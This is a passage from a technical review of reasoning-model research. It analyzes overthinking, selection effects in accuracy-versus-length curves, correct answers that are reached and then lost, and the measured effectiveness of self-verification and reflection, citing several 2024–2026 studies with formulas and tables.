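The one-dimensional model also fits mathematics problems poorly. It gives partial credit to near misses, but if the correct answer is 69, 70 is as wrong as 500. Random scatter would also rarely turn a wrong whole number into the right one. On GSM8K, the early gain was 5.1 points when only 17.8% of the answers were wrong, so the language model corrected at least a quarter of its mistakes.

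Some of the early gain was probably real correction, not just the result of "Wait" making the model switch at random between two candidates, such as 84 and 69. This narrower version of the idea is more plausible, but 82.2% of answers were correct at the start, so equal rates of switching in both directions would have spoiled far more answers than they fixed. For accuracy to rise, wrong answers must have been more than 4.6 times as likely to change to correct ones as correct answers were to change to wrong ones.

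Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, use a model that suits right-or-wrong answers better. It describes repeated rounds in which a language model sees its previous answer and answers again. In each round, a correct answer becomes wrong with probability $a$, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability $b$. If $p_0$ is the initial accuracy, accuracy after $i$ rounds is

$$p_i = L + (1 - a - b)^i (p_0 - L), \qquad L = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

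For example, if $a$ = 5% and $b$ = 15%, accuracy approaches 75% from any starting point, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 82% gets worse. As long as $a + b$ is less than 1, accuracy moves toward $L$ without reversing direction.

Accuracy across a whole test can still rise and then fall, because the rates can differ between questions. Suppose a model starts with 80 of 100 questions right. Each round, it fixes half of the remaining wrong answers and loses 2% of the initially right answers that are still right, and no answer changes more than once. Accuracy climbs from 80% to about 93% after three rounds and falls to about 79% after 15. In this example, the rounds really do fix some answers and spoil others, and the curve has the same general shape as the one Ghosal and colleagues attribute to variance.

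### Counting only the traces still running

A curve that plots accuracy only among traces still running can fall even when no answer gets worse. Suppose four traces, each on a different problem, are still running at 2,000 tokens. If researchers forced an answer from each, three would be right and one wrong, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the traces with right answers then finish, while the other two continue with their answers unchanged. At 2,500 tokens, one of the two running traces has the right answer, so accuracy is 50%.

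Finishing early can be a very strong sign that a response is correct. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was limited to 512 tokens, 37.4% of its responses ended on their own, and 99.0% of those were correct. Accuracy was 31.8% among the responses that the limit cut off.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give an exact way to separate this selection effect from changes in the answers. Call the traces that reach some length $T$ group $G$, and those that also reach a later length $T'$ group $G'$. If $\text{acc}(G, T)$ is the share of group $G$ whose forced answers at length $T$ are correct, then

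$$\text{acc}(G', T') - \text{acc}(G, T) = \underbrace{\text{acc}(G', T') - \text{acc}(G', T)}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(G', T) - \text{acc}(G, T)}_{\text{changed membership}}$$

The changed-answers term is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later lengths among traces that reach the later length. The changed-membership term is the earlier accuracy of those traces minus the earlier accuracy of the whole group. In the four-trace case, the changed-answers term is zero and the changed-membership term is 50 − 75 = −25 points.

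They applied the identity to MATH-500 problems of medium and high difficulty, with one trace per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they forced an answer from a copy of the trace and let the original continue. Between 2,048 and 2,560 tokens, for example, the number of the 1.5B model's traces still running fell from 270 to 222, and the average accuracy of the running traces fell from 56.7% to 51.8%. The accuracy of the 222 remaining traces rose by 3.6 points over this interval, but losing the other 48 lowered the average by 8.5 points.

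Each row of the table adds up these steps from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except the last, which covers a separate run from 4,096 to 16,384. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Change in curve | Changed answers | Changed membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
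| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer budget | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the traces still running improved on balance. Where the curve fell, it was because the set of running traces had changed. Qwen3.5-2B's curve rose. The 95% interval for changed answers excluded zero in every row but the last.

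These gains apply only to the traces still running, so they are smaller when measured over the whole test. The step-by-step figures imply that the 1.5B model gained a net 17 correct answers after 2,048 tokens, or 4.6 points over all 367 problems. The 7B model gained 28 correct answers over 262 problems, or 10.7 points.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also sorted traces by their final length, as in the natural-length curves. For both the 1.5B and 7B models, accuracy fell by about nine points with every additional 512 tokens. Most of this decline came from traces that hit the token limit. Among traces that ended on their own, the decline was only 2.4 points for the 1.5B model and 1.1 for the 7B, and the interval for the 7B included zero.

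### Unfinished traces and blocked endings

Selection can explain the decline in curves that count only traces still running, and much of the decline in natural-length curves. It can't explain the decline in the forced-continuation curves of Ghosal and colleagues or of Zhou, Ling and colleagues, because those curves include every problem at every length. Zhou, Rong and Lin's conclusion that the declining curves in the literature come largely from selection is therefore too broad.

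The results are compatible because they concern different traces. Ghosal and colleagues made finished traces continue, whereas Zhou, Rong and Lin followed traces that the model had not yet ended. Suppose that by 1,000 tokens, six of ten traces have finished with correct answers, and one of the four still running would be correct if stopped now, for a total of seven correct answers. If the four continue and one more becomes correct, the total rises to eight. But if software also forces the six finished traces to continue, and two of them change to wrong answers, the total falls to six, even though the unfinished traces improve as before.

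Most traces that end early on an easy test already contain the correct answer, so forcing them to continue can do little good and may do harm. Unfinished traces more often still have a mistake to fix, and although they can also lose a correct answer as they continue, this was rare in Zhou, Rong and Lin's tests. The collapse on GSM8K is a reason to avoid repeatedly forcing a model to continue when it tries to stop, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend spending the tokens on several separate traces instead. The collapse is not a reason to expect a higher token limit to hurt, because raising the limit only gives unfinished traces more room.

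The evidence is most limited for large models and long token budgets. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Zhou, Rong and Lin tested a model above 8 billion parameters, and both studied only mathematics. Zhou, Rong and Lin capped most of their runs at 4,096 tokens. Their run to 16,384 tokens gave an estimated improvement of 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8. The interval is wide partly because only about 40 traces were still running at the end. Lorup's continuations to 80,000 tokens suggest that unfinished traces can keep improving for much longer, but these results come from one 9-billion-parameter model.

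Outside researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models because their traces are hidden, and scores at different effort settings are no substitute.

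## Correct answers reached and then lost

Average accuracy combines the answers that further reasoning corrects with those it makes wrong. To count the answers that become wrong, researchers have the model answer at successive points along each reasoning trace and mark each answer right or wrong.

The pens trace reaches 69 but ends with 84. If the model were forced to answer after the first step, it might give 84, but after the subtraction or the check it would give 69. With the final answer included, the marks are wrong, right, right, wrong, so the trace reached the correct answer and then lost it.

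### Verbose and harmful overthinking

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each trace into $N$ steps at its line breaks and force an answer after every step. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer after step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, where $z_0$ is for the answer given with no reasoning and $z_N$ is for the final answer. The first correct point, $\tau$, is the smallest $i$ for which $z_i = 1$.

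They call all reasoning after $\tau$ overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still correct, because the extra steps cost tokens but did no damage. It is harmful if the final answer is wrong. The harmful-overthinking rate on a set of questions $D$ is the share of questions with a harmful trace:

$$H = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau(x) < \infty \ \text{ and } \ z_N(x) = 0\right]$$

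Here $\tau = \infty$ means that no forced answer was ever correct.

They also calculate how accurate a model would be if software stopped every trace at its first correct point. Nobody could deploy such software, since it would need the answer key. The gain in accuracy always equals the harmful-overthinking rate, $H$. If 70 of 100 traces end with the right answer and 8 others had it at some earlier point, $H$ is 8%, and stopping there raises accuracy from 70% to 78%.

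A forced answer isn't necessarily one the model had settled on. To force an answer, Caldarella and colleagues add text that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." When Zhou, Rong and Lin ended the reasoning in 160 partial traces without supplying the start of an answer, 69% produced no answer. When an answer did appear, it and the forced answer were either both correct or both wrong 85.7% of the time. "Reaching" a correct answer therefore means only that the model would give it if forced to answer at that point.

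Verbose overthinking is very common. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five open-weight models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Some of these tokens are checks that look unnecessary only in hindsight, because they left the answer unchanged.

### Losses on images, science and mathematics

Caldarella and colleagues tested five open-weight models that reason about images (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six benchmarks covering diagrams, general visual questions and visual math. Perfect stopping would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. The gain ranged from 3.9 to 7.8 points on AI2D, a diagram question set, and was larger on harder tests. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 21%, but it also reports a gain of 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision,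 a benchmark of math problems with figures.

Many of the image questions needed little reasoning. MM-Eureka scored 82.1% on AI2D when made to answer immediately and 82.8% with its usual traces. Stopping each trace once its answer had stayed the same for five steps roughly halved the length of the traces but lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

They found still higher rates for two models working only with text, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and on AIME 2025.

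| Model and test | Steps per trace | Accuracy with no reasoning | Final accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at first correct point | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 125.5 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 177.1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 372.5 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 514.2 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

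AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rates measured on it are imprecise. If they are accurate, Qwen3 could have solved nearly all of the problems by stopping its reasoning at the right point.

They also found that once a trace had reached a correct answer, the chance that its answer was still correct fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. But even R1-VL, which wrote the most unnecessary steps of the five image models, averaged only 46 steps per trace on MathVerse, another visual mathematics benchmark. Few traces can have run for another 100 steps, and those that did probably came from problems the model found hard. Much of the fall may therefore come from which traces were still running rather than from the extra steps themselves.

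### What goes wrong after the last correct point

To find the causes, Caldarella and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B, analyze 4,842 harmful traces from the image models. It compared each trace up to its last correct point with the complete trace and labeled the main mistake as a visual error, a logical error or a miscalculation.

In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then made a false observation about the right-hand side of the picture and answered five. In another, the model had to name the animal that would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It changed its answer from krill, which was correct, to herring, even though it predicted in its explanation that herring would increase.

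Miscalculation was not the most common error for any combination of model and benchmark. Visual errors made up 73.8% of ThinkLite-VL's cases on MathVision, and logical errors made up 70.9% of R1-VL's on MathVerse. But "logical" included any change of answer without new visual or numerical evidence. The judging model was also instructed to choose one of the three error labels even in ambiguous cases, and no label covered lucky guesses, so a lucky correct answer that was later changed to a wrong one would have been recorded as one of these errors.

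### Six models probed more thoroughly

A single forced answer can be right by chance. To reduce this problem, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 answers about every 256 tokens along each reasoning trace. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 963 questions.

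Let $P(k)$ be the share of the 16 answers that are correct at point $k$, $L(k)$ the number of reasoning tokens up to that point, and $n$ the end of the trace. Guan and colleagues find the earliest point, $k^*$, at which $P(k)$ is highest. They then define two measures:

$$\text{Overthinking Ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)} \qquad\qquad \text{Accuracy Degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

The Overthinking Ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after the point where accuracy is highest. Accuracy Degradation is the drop in accuracy from that point to the end of the trace. For example, if accuracy peaks at 1,000 tokens with 14 of 16 answers correct, and 12 of 16 are correct at the end of a 4,000-token trace, the ratio is 75% and the degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

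Across all six models, the ratio averaged 64.3% and the degradation 9.03 points.

| Test | Answer format | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | Whole number | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Program | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

On MATH-500, the models wrote the largest share of their tokens after the best point but lost the least accuracy, so long stretches of unneeded reasoning can be almost harmless. Degradation also varied between runs, with two traces by the same model on the same question differing by about 10 points on average.

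### How hindsight inflates the figures

Both methods pick out a good moment in hindsight, so they can show losses where reasoning did no harm. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses independently at each of five probes, the last of which is its final answer. The chance that at least one of the first four guesses is right is $1 - (3/4)^4$, or about 68%, and the chance that the last one is wrong is 75%. Multiplying these, about 51% of traces would seem to reach the correct answer and then lose it. With more probes, the share approaches 75%.

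Caldarella and colleagues probed each GPQA trace well over 100 times on average, but successive answers in a trace are usually related, so these amount to far fewer than 100 independent guesses. Of the traces that ended wrong, 50% of Qwen3's and 57% of InternS1's had given the correct option at some point. Two independent guesses per trace would produce a rate of 44%, and three would produce 58%. A little guessing could therefore account for the GPQA rates, though this doesn't show that the models were guessing.

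They reply to the guessing objection that, among image questions a model got right at some point, the harmful rate was 24% for open answers and 11% for multiple choice. Random fluctuation should cause more harm on multiple-choice questions, because a guess is much more likely to be right when there are only a few options.

This is a good argument that blind guessing isn't the whole explanation, because a random whole number from 0 to 999 would rarely match an AIME answer. But the open questions were not the same as the multiple-choice ones, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty and trace length. A model can also switch between a few candidate answers on an open question. If its forced answers to the pens problem switch at random between 69 and 84, almost every trace will have produced 69 at some point, and about half will end with 84.

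Guan and colleagues' Accuracy Degradation has a similar bias. It can't be negative, because the end of the trace is one of the points compared, so random variation can only add to it. An average trace in their study had roughly 32 probing points. If the true chance of a correct answer were 50% at every point, the highest-scoring point would score about 75% with 16 answers per point. The measured degradation would then be about 25 points, even though the true chance of a correct answer never changed.

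Their own check shows some of this effect. Using only 4, 8 or 12 of the 16 answers gave average degradations of 11.07, 9.87 and 9.34 points, compared with 9.03 for all 16. These values closely follow $7.0 + 8.2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of answers used at each point in the trace. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of answers would give a degradation of about 7 points, so about 2 of the 9.03 points would be sampling noise. The other 7 would still come from choosing the best moment in hindsight. The bias is largest when a model is unsure, which probably helps explain why GPQA looks so much worse than MATH-500, where the models averaged almost 95%.

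### Luck or fragile correctness

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that some losses come from "fragile correctness", a hypothesized state in which a model favors the correct answer but further reasoning can move it away. In the post's experiments on 1,198 multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemma 4-12b-it reached and then lost a correct answer on 12.2% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and on 28.8% of those from GPQA.

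When the author reran the questions with losses from the beginning, 46.8% showed a loss again, far more than among comparison questions. In about a quarter of these repeated losses, the model had given the correct answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which is harder to attribute to guessing. The others may occur only because some questions are hard, since a model that doesn't know the answer can reach it by luck and then abandon it on every run.

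In the comments, a reader suggested keeping the trace up to the correct answer and sampling new continuations from there. The author replied that this wouldn't rule out luck either, because a model that guesses right on a hard question will often switch to a wrong answer. The objection is weaker for mathematics problems with open answers, where a lucky guess is less likely.

### The answer now and the final answer

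Zhou, Rong and Lin ran this kind of experiment on MATH-500. It rests on a distinction between two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The first, which they call the commitment, is the chance that an answer forced now would be correct. The second, the verdict, is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Write them as $c_t$ and $v_t$. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

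$$c_t - v_t$$

Even an accurate forecast of whether a trace will end correctly may not be enough to decide whether to stop it early. Suppose the forecast is 50% for two traces, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lower it by 25 in the second.

Following that forecast over time doesn't help either. If an accurate forecast gives a 60% chance of success now, its average value after the next step must also be 60%, because it already accounts for any foreseeable change. The forecast $v_t$ therefore satisfies $\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1} \mid \text{trace so far}] = v_t$ and has no predictable trend, even when further reasoning is likely to spoil the current answer. Detecting the expected loss requires comparing the forecast with the chance that the current answer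 is correct.

### Fresh continuations from 379 correct answers

To measure the gap, Zhou, Rong and Lin went back to their 1.5B model's traces, which included a forced answer every 512 tokens. They took the first correct forced answer in every trace that had one within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, which gave 379 points. From each point, they sampled four new continuations, keeping the original limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole trace.

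Because the forced answer was correct at every point, any wrong ending counted as a loss. The continuations ended with the correct answer 96.4% of the time, an average loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. At least two lost it at 13 points, and all four lost it at three of those.

The experiment also shows that choosing traces by their outcome can exaggerate the risk of losing a correct answer. At 12 of the points, the original trace had ended wrong, so those traces alone would suggest that the correct answer is always lost there. New continuations from the same 12 points kept it 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other points. The original losses were therefore partly due to chance, but these 12 points were also much riskier than the rest.

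Losses were similarly concentrated in a larger set of runs, with eight new traces on each of 367 problems. Of these 2,936 traces, 100 (3.4%) had a correct answer within 2,048 tokens but ended wrong, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these losses. Temporary losses were more common: 40 of the original traces on the 367 problems changed from a correct forced answer to a wrong one at some point, but most of them ended correctly.

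Zhou, Rong and Lin also calculated the most accuracy that early stopping could add. They used an oracle, a hypothetical rule with access to the answer key, which stops each trace at its first correct checkpoint and otherwise lets it run. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% on 110 traces from the 1.5B model, and from 77.5% to 80.0% on 80 traces from a 7B model. Each gain comes from just two traces, and the intervals for both gains start at zero. A practical stopping rule limited to the same checkpoints could gain no more accuracy than this, though it might save many tokens.

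### Why the estimates differ

Hindsight alone can't explain why these losses are smaller than those Caldarella and colleagues report. The oracle also uses hindsight, in essentially the same calculation as stopping at the first correct point. Yet it gains about 2 points on MATH-500, compared with nearly 10 on the image benchmarks and 20 to 33 on GPQA and AIME.

The size of the degradation seems to depend heavily on the task. Guan and colleagues and Zhou, Rong and Lin both tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On MATH-500, Guan and colleagues measured a degradation of 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 points that Zhou, Rong and Lin's oracle found on that benchmark's harder problems. On GPQA, the same model's degradation was 25.6 points. The two methods therefore roughly agree on the same model and test, and most of the difference appears when the questions change. GPQA has only four options and the model gets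 about half the questions wrong, so some of the 25.6 points probably come from guessing and noise. Nobody has yet separated that part from real losses.

Frequent probing also raises the count of lost answers, because it catches correct answers that appear only briefly. In a set of 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found five losses when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they forced one every 256. Their main runs had at most eight checkpoints per trace. Caldarella and colleagues probed after every line break, or hundreds of times per AIME trace.

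The number of answers sampled at each probe probably matters too. A single lucky answer counts as a full success in the harmful-overthinking rate, whereas one correct answer out of 16 adds at most 6 points to Accuracy Degradation. This may partly explain why Guan and colleagues found an average degradation of only 4.9 points on AIME, while Caldarella and colleagues found a harmful rate of 33%. But the models also differed, and longer reasoning leaves more time to lose an answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin's 1.5B model, the only one they ran on AIME, rarely reached a correct answer within 4,096 tokens. Only 12 of 120 traces had one early, and none of the 12 lost it, but that is too few to conclude much.

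Image questions add a source of error that text-only mathematics lacks, since a model can misread the picture again at any step. The image models were also trained differently. The most useful missing experiment would run Zhou, Rong and Lin's continuation test on GPQA and the image benchmarks, starting from correct answers chosen without regard to how the traces ended. It would show how often models lose those answers, though on multiple-choice questions some would still be lucky guesses.

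For the leading commercial models, the LessWrong post can cite only total scores from Anthropic's system cards. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both scored lower at max effort than at xhigh on FrontierCode Main, a programming benchmark. These totals can't show whether the models reached a working solution at max effort and then abandoned it.

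## What self-verification does inside a trace

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer because they are checking it. Suppose the pens trace contains the line 7 × 12 = 82 and arrives at 67. To correct this, the model has to detect an error, locate the bad line, repair it, and replace the answer 67 with 69. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, it might compute 67 + 15 = 82 and detect that 82 isn't a multiple of 12, but wrongly locate the error in the subtraction.

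*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection and correction separately in older chat models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have fixed many answers it had not flagged as wrong. Giving the models their own guesses at the error's location lowered their correction rates to 15.5% and 12.8%, perhaps because the guesses were often wrong. Newer reasoning models are better at locating errors.

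A model can also check its answer correctly and still submit the wrong one. In *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, Rathva (2026) ran three open-weight reasoning models on 15 competition problems. On one problem, where the right answer was 797, QwQ-32B reached 34, correctly showed that 34 was wrong, and submitted it anyway.

### When a check raises accuracy

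A single round of the model in *MarkovScale* shows when checking is worthwhile. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right before the check, $a$ the share of right answers that it spoils, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs, accuracy after the check is

$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)c$$

As an illustration, take $a$ = 2% and $c$ = 10%, and 100 questions.

| Right before the check | Spoiled | Repaired | Right after the check |
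|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 62.8 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 89.2 |

The same check raises accuracy when 60% of the initial answers are right but lowers it when 90% are, because there are then nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair. It breaks even at an initial accuracy of $p = c/(a+c)$, or about 83%, where $a$ is the fraction of right answers the check spoils and $c$ is the fraction of wrong answers it repairs.

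Measuring the two rates separately goes back to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which calls $1-a$ the confidence level and $c$ the critique score. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 Turbo, by asking the same question again each round. The predictions fit well.

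Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, recounts earlier attempts at self-correction in which researchers asked chat models to critique and revise their own answers without outside feedback. Accuracy on grade-school problems fell below that of the first attempt. Those models hadn't gone through the reinforcement learning that trains reasoning models to check their work routinely, so the failures are mostly of historical interest.

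The formula is limited because $a$ and $c$ may change with accuracy. A highly accurate model probably fails only on questions it finds very hard, and those errors may be difficult to correct. This could explain why the most accurate model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%.

### A theorem about checking each step

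A model can also check each step before moving on. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove when this helps in a simplified setting. A problem takes $n$ steps, and the model proposes a correct next step with probability $\mu$. It then accepts the step or rejects it and tries again. Accepting one wrong step ruins the answer. Let $e_-$ be the chance that the model rejects a correct step and $e_+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Without checks, accuracy is $\mu^n$. With checks and unlimited attempts, it is

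$$\left(\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}\right)^n$$

By the theorem, checking does at least as well as not checking if and only if $e_- + e_+ \le 1$. The fraction in brackets is the share of accepted steps that are correct. It is larger than $\mu$ exactly when correct steps pass the check more often than wrong ones, that is, when $e_- + e_+ < 1$.

Even a poor checker can help a lot. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct, and the model rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Then 93% of accepted steps are correct. On a ten-step problem, accuracy rises from 11% to 50%, and the model needs about 17 proposals instead of ten.

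This is much more encouraging than the first formula, where a check with low error rates did harm at 90% accuracy. The difference arises because the theorem assumes that each new attempt after a rejection is as likely to be right as the first, so an accurate model that wrongly rejects a correct step will probably produce another correct one. In practice, a model often rejects a step because it is struggling, and its next attempt may be no better. Yu and colleagues also analyze this case and find that checking then starts to do harm at a lower rate of wrongly rejected steps.

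Hegde measured how poorly retries can work, using Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school problems. A separate detector flagged 540 answers for a retry, and 87.6% of them were wrong. The retries repaired only 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 74.6% of the flagged right ones, for a net gain of eight correct answers. If retries repair a share $R$ of the flagged wrong answers and spoil a share $D$ of the flagged right ones, they raise accuracy only when more than $D/(R+D)$ of the flagged answers are wrong. Here that threshold was 85.9%, just below the detector's 87.6%, so the gain was small even though the detector was very precise.

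Yu and colleagues tested their theory on tiny networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained on multiplication and Sudoku without natural language. Checking generally helped the larger networks, especially when they rarely rejected correct steps. Reinforcement learning on multiplication then made the networks reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, so they became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. One reason is that false rejections use up the limited attempts during training, so leniency earns more reward.

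### How often checks change an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks from each of eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

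Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates the value of the checks. Most first answers were right, so there was little to correct, and a trace that confirms a right answer five times adds five confirmatory reflections to the count. A better measure is the share of errors that the extra reasoning removes. Kang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with a detector that ended the reasoning at the first candidate answer. The error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6% on MATH-500 and from 29.2% to 35.0% on AIME 2025. Some of this increase may have come from the detector stopping traces too early, but the reasoning it cut off was probably useful.

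The models also reflected more on easy problems, where checks have the fewest wrong answers to repair, than on hard ones.

These counts leave out checks that happen before the first candidate answer. If a model writes 7 × 12 = 82, corrects the slip and then reaches the right answer, 69, the correction counts as part of a successful first try. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines checks of intermediate results in four open-weight models, with GPT-5 as the labeler. It separates "rethinks", which change the approach to the problem, from "rechecks", which test a result the model already has. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and about 85% to 95% of them only confirmed the earlier result. But these checks may still fix errors more often than checks of a finished answer do. Skipping checks that looked unnecessary reduced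 token use by up to 20.3% at similar accuracy.

### Shallow and deeper reflection

Many checks fail because they repeat the original reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after giving an initial answer to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five answers, all by changing the formatting, while QwQ's fixed none and made three correct answers wrong. The models often looked for errors but rarely analyzed why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy in response.

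Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. With this prompt, the model corrected its answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

That is a repair rate of 69%, but the experiment included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 87.0% of the AIME problems in the paper's data right. At that accuracy, a check that repairs 69% of wrong answers raises accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 10% of right answers wrong. On MATH, an easier set where the model's accuracy is 96.3%, the limit is under 3%. The experiment also didn't compare the prompt with letting the model try again from the same point, which might have fixed some of the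 62.

Newer models may check themselves better. Chen and colleagues found that in MiniMax-M2, a more recent open-weight model, self-monitoring was more common in traces that reached the right answer, unlike in the earlier models. This is only a correlation, and most of the reflection was still simple monitoring. Chen and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

### What training on reflections teaches

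Training on traces full of checks after the first answer makes models better, which is odd if those checks add so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the original model write the final answer from each cut. This gave six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the one with the least.

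Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 4.05 points higher on average when trained on traces cut at the sixth answer than when trained on traces cut at the first. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on more reflection also led the models to write thousands more tokens of reflection, but the extra text itself had almost no benefit.

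Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the model several ways to solve the same problem. They didn't test this explanation directly, but other results also suggest that learning to check can improve the first attempt. Yu and colleagues found that some of their tiny networks got better at multiplication after learning to verify steps, even with verification switched off.

Examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a corrective reflection from 0% to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed, and at every share, the trained models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the accuracy of their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but added 0.3 points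 or less through reflection.

### Valid steps in an unfamiliar form

A checker that rejects correct work can turn right answers into wrong ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning as checkers on linear equations, where a program can determine exactly which steps are valid. They gave the models worked solutions and asked whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid, and which step went wrong first.

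Some solutions used the usual method. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, that means collecting the x terms, then the numbers, and dividing to get x = −6. Others included a valid but unusual step, such as doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. When every step was valid, the three models recognized this in 92% to 98% of the usual solutions but only 15% to 24% of the unusual ones.

Detours that can introduce false solutions, such as squaring both sides, can't account for most of the rejections. A strict reader might object to them, but they made up only a third of the set, and the altered solutions included checks for false solutions.

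On the altered solutions, the checkers did not meet the condition in Yu and colleagues' theorem, if we apply it to whole solutions instead of single steps. Qwen3-14B accepted 16% of the valid solutions and 32% of those with an error that led to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS 20B accepted 24% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a model resampled every rejected solution here, its accuracy would not improve with GPT-OSS 20B as the checker and would fall with Qwen3-14B.

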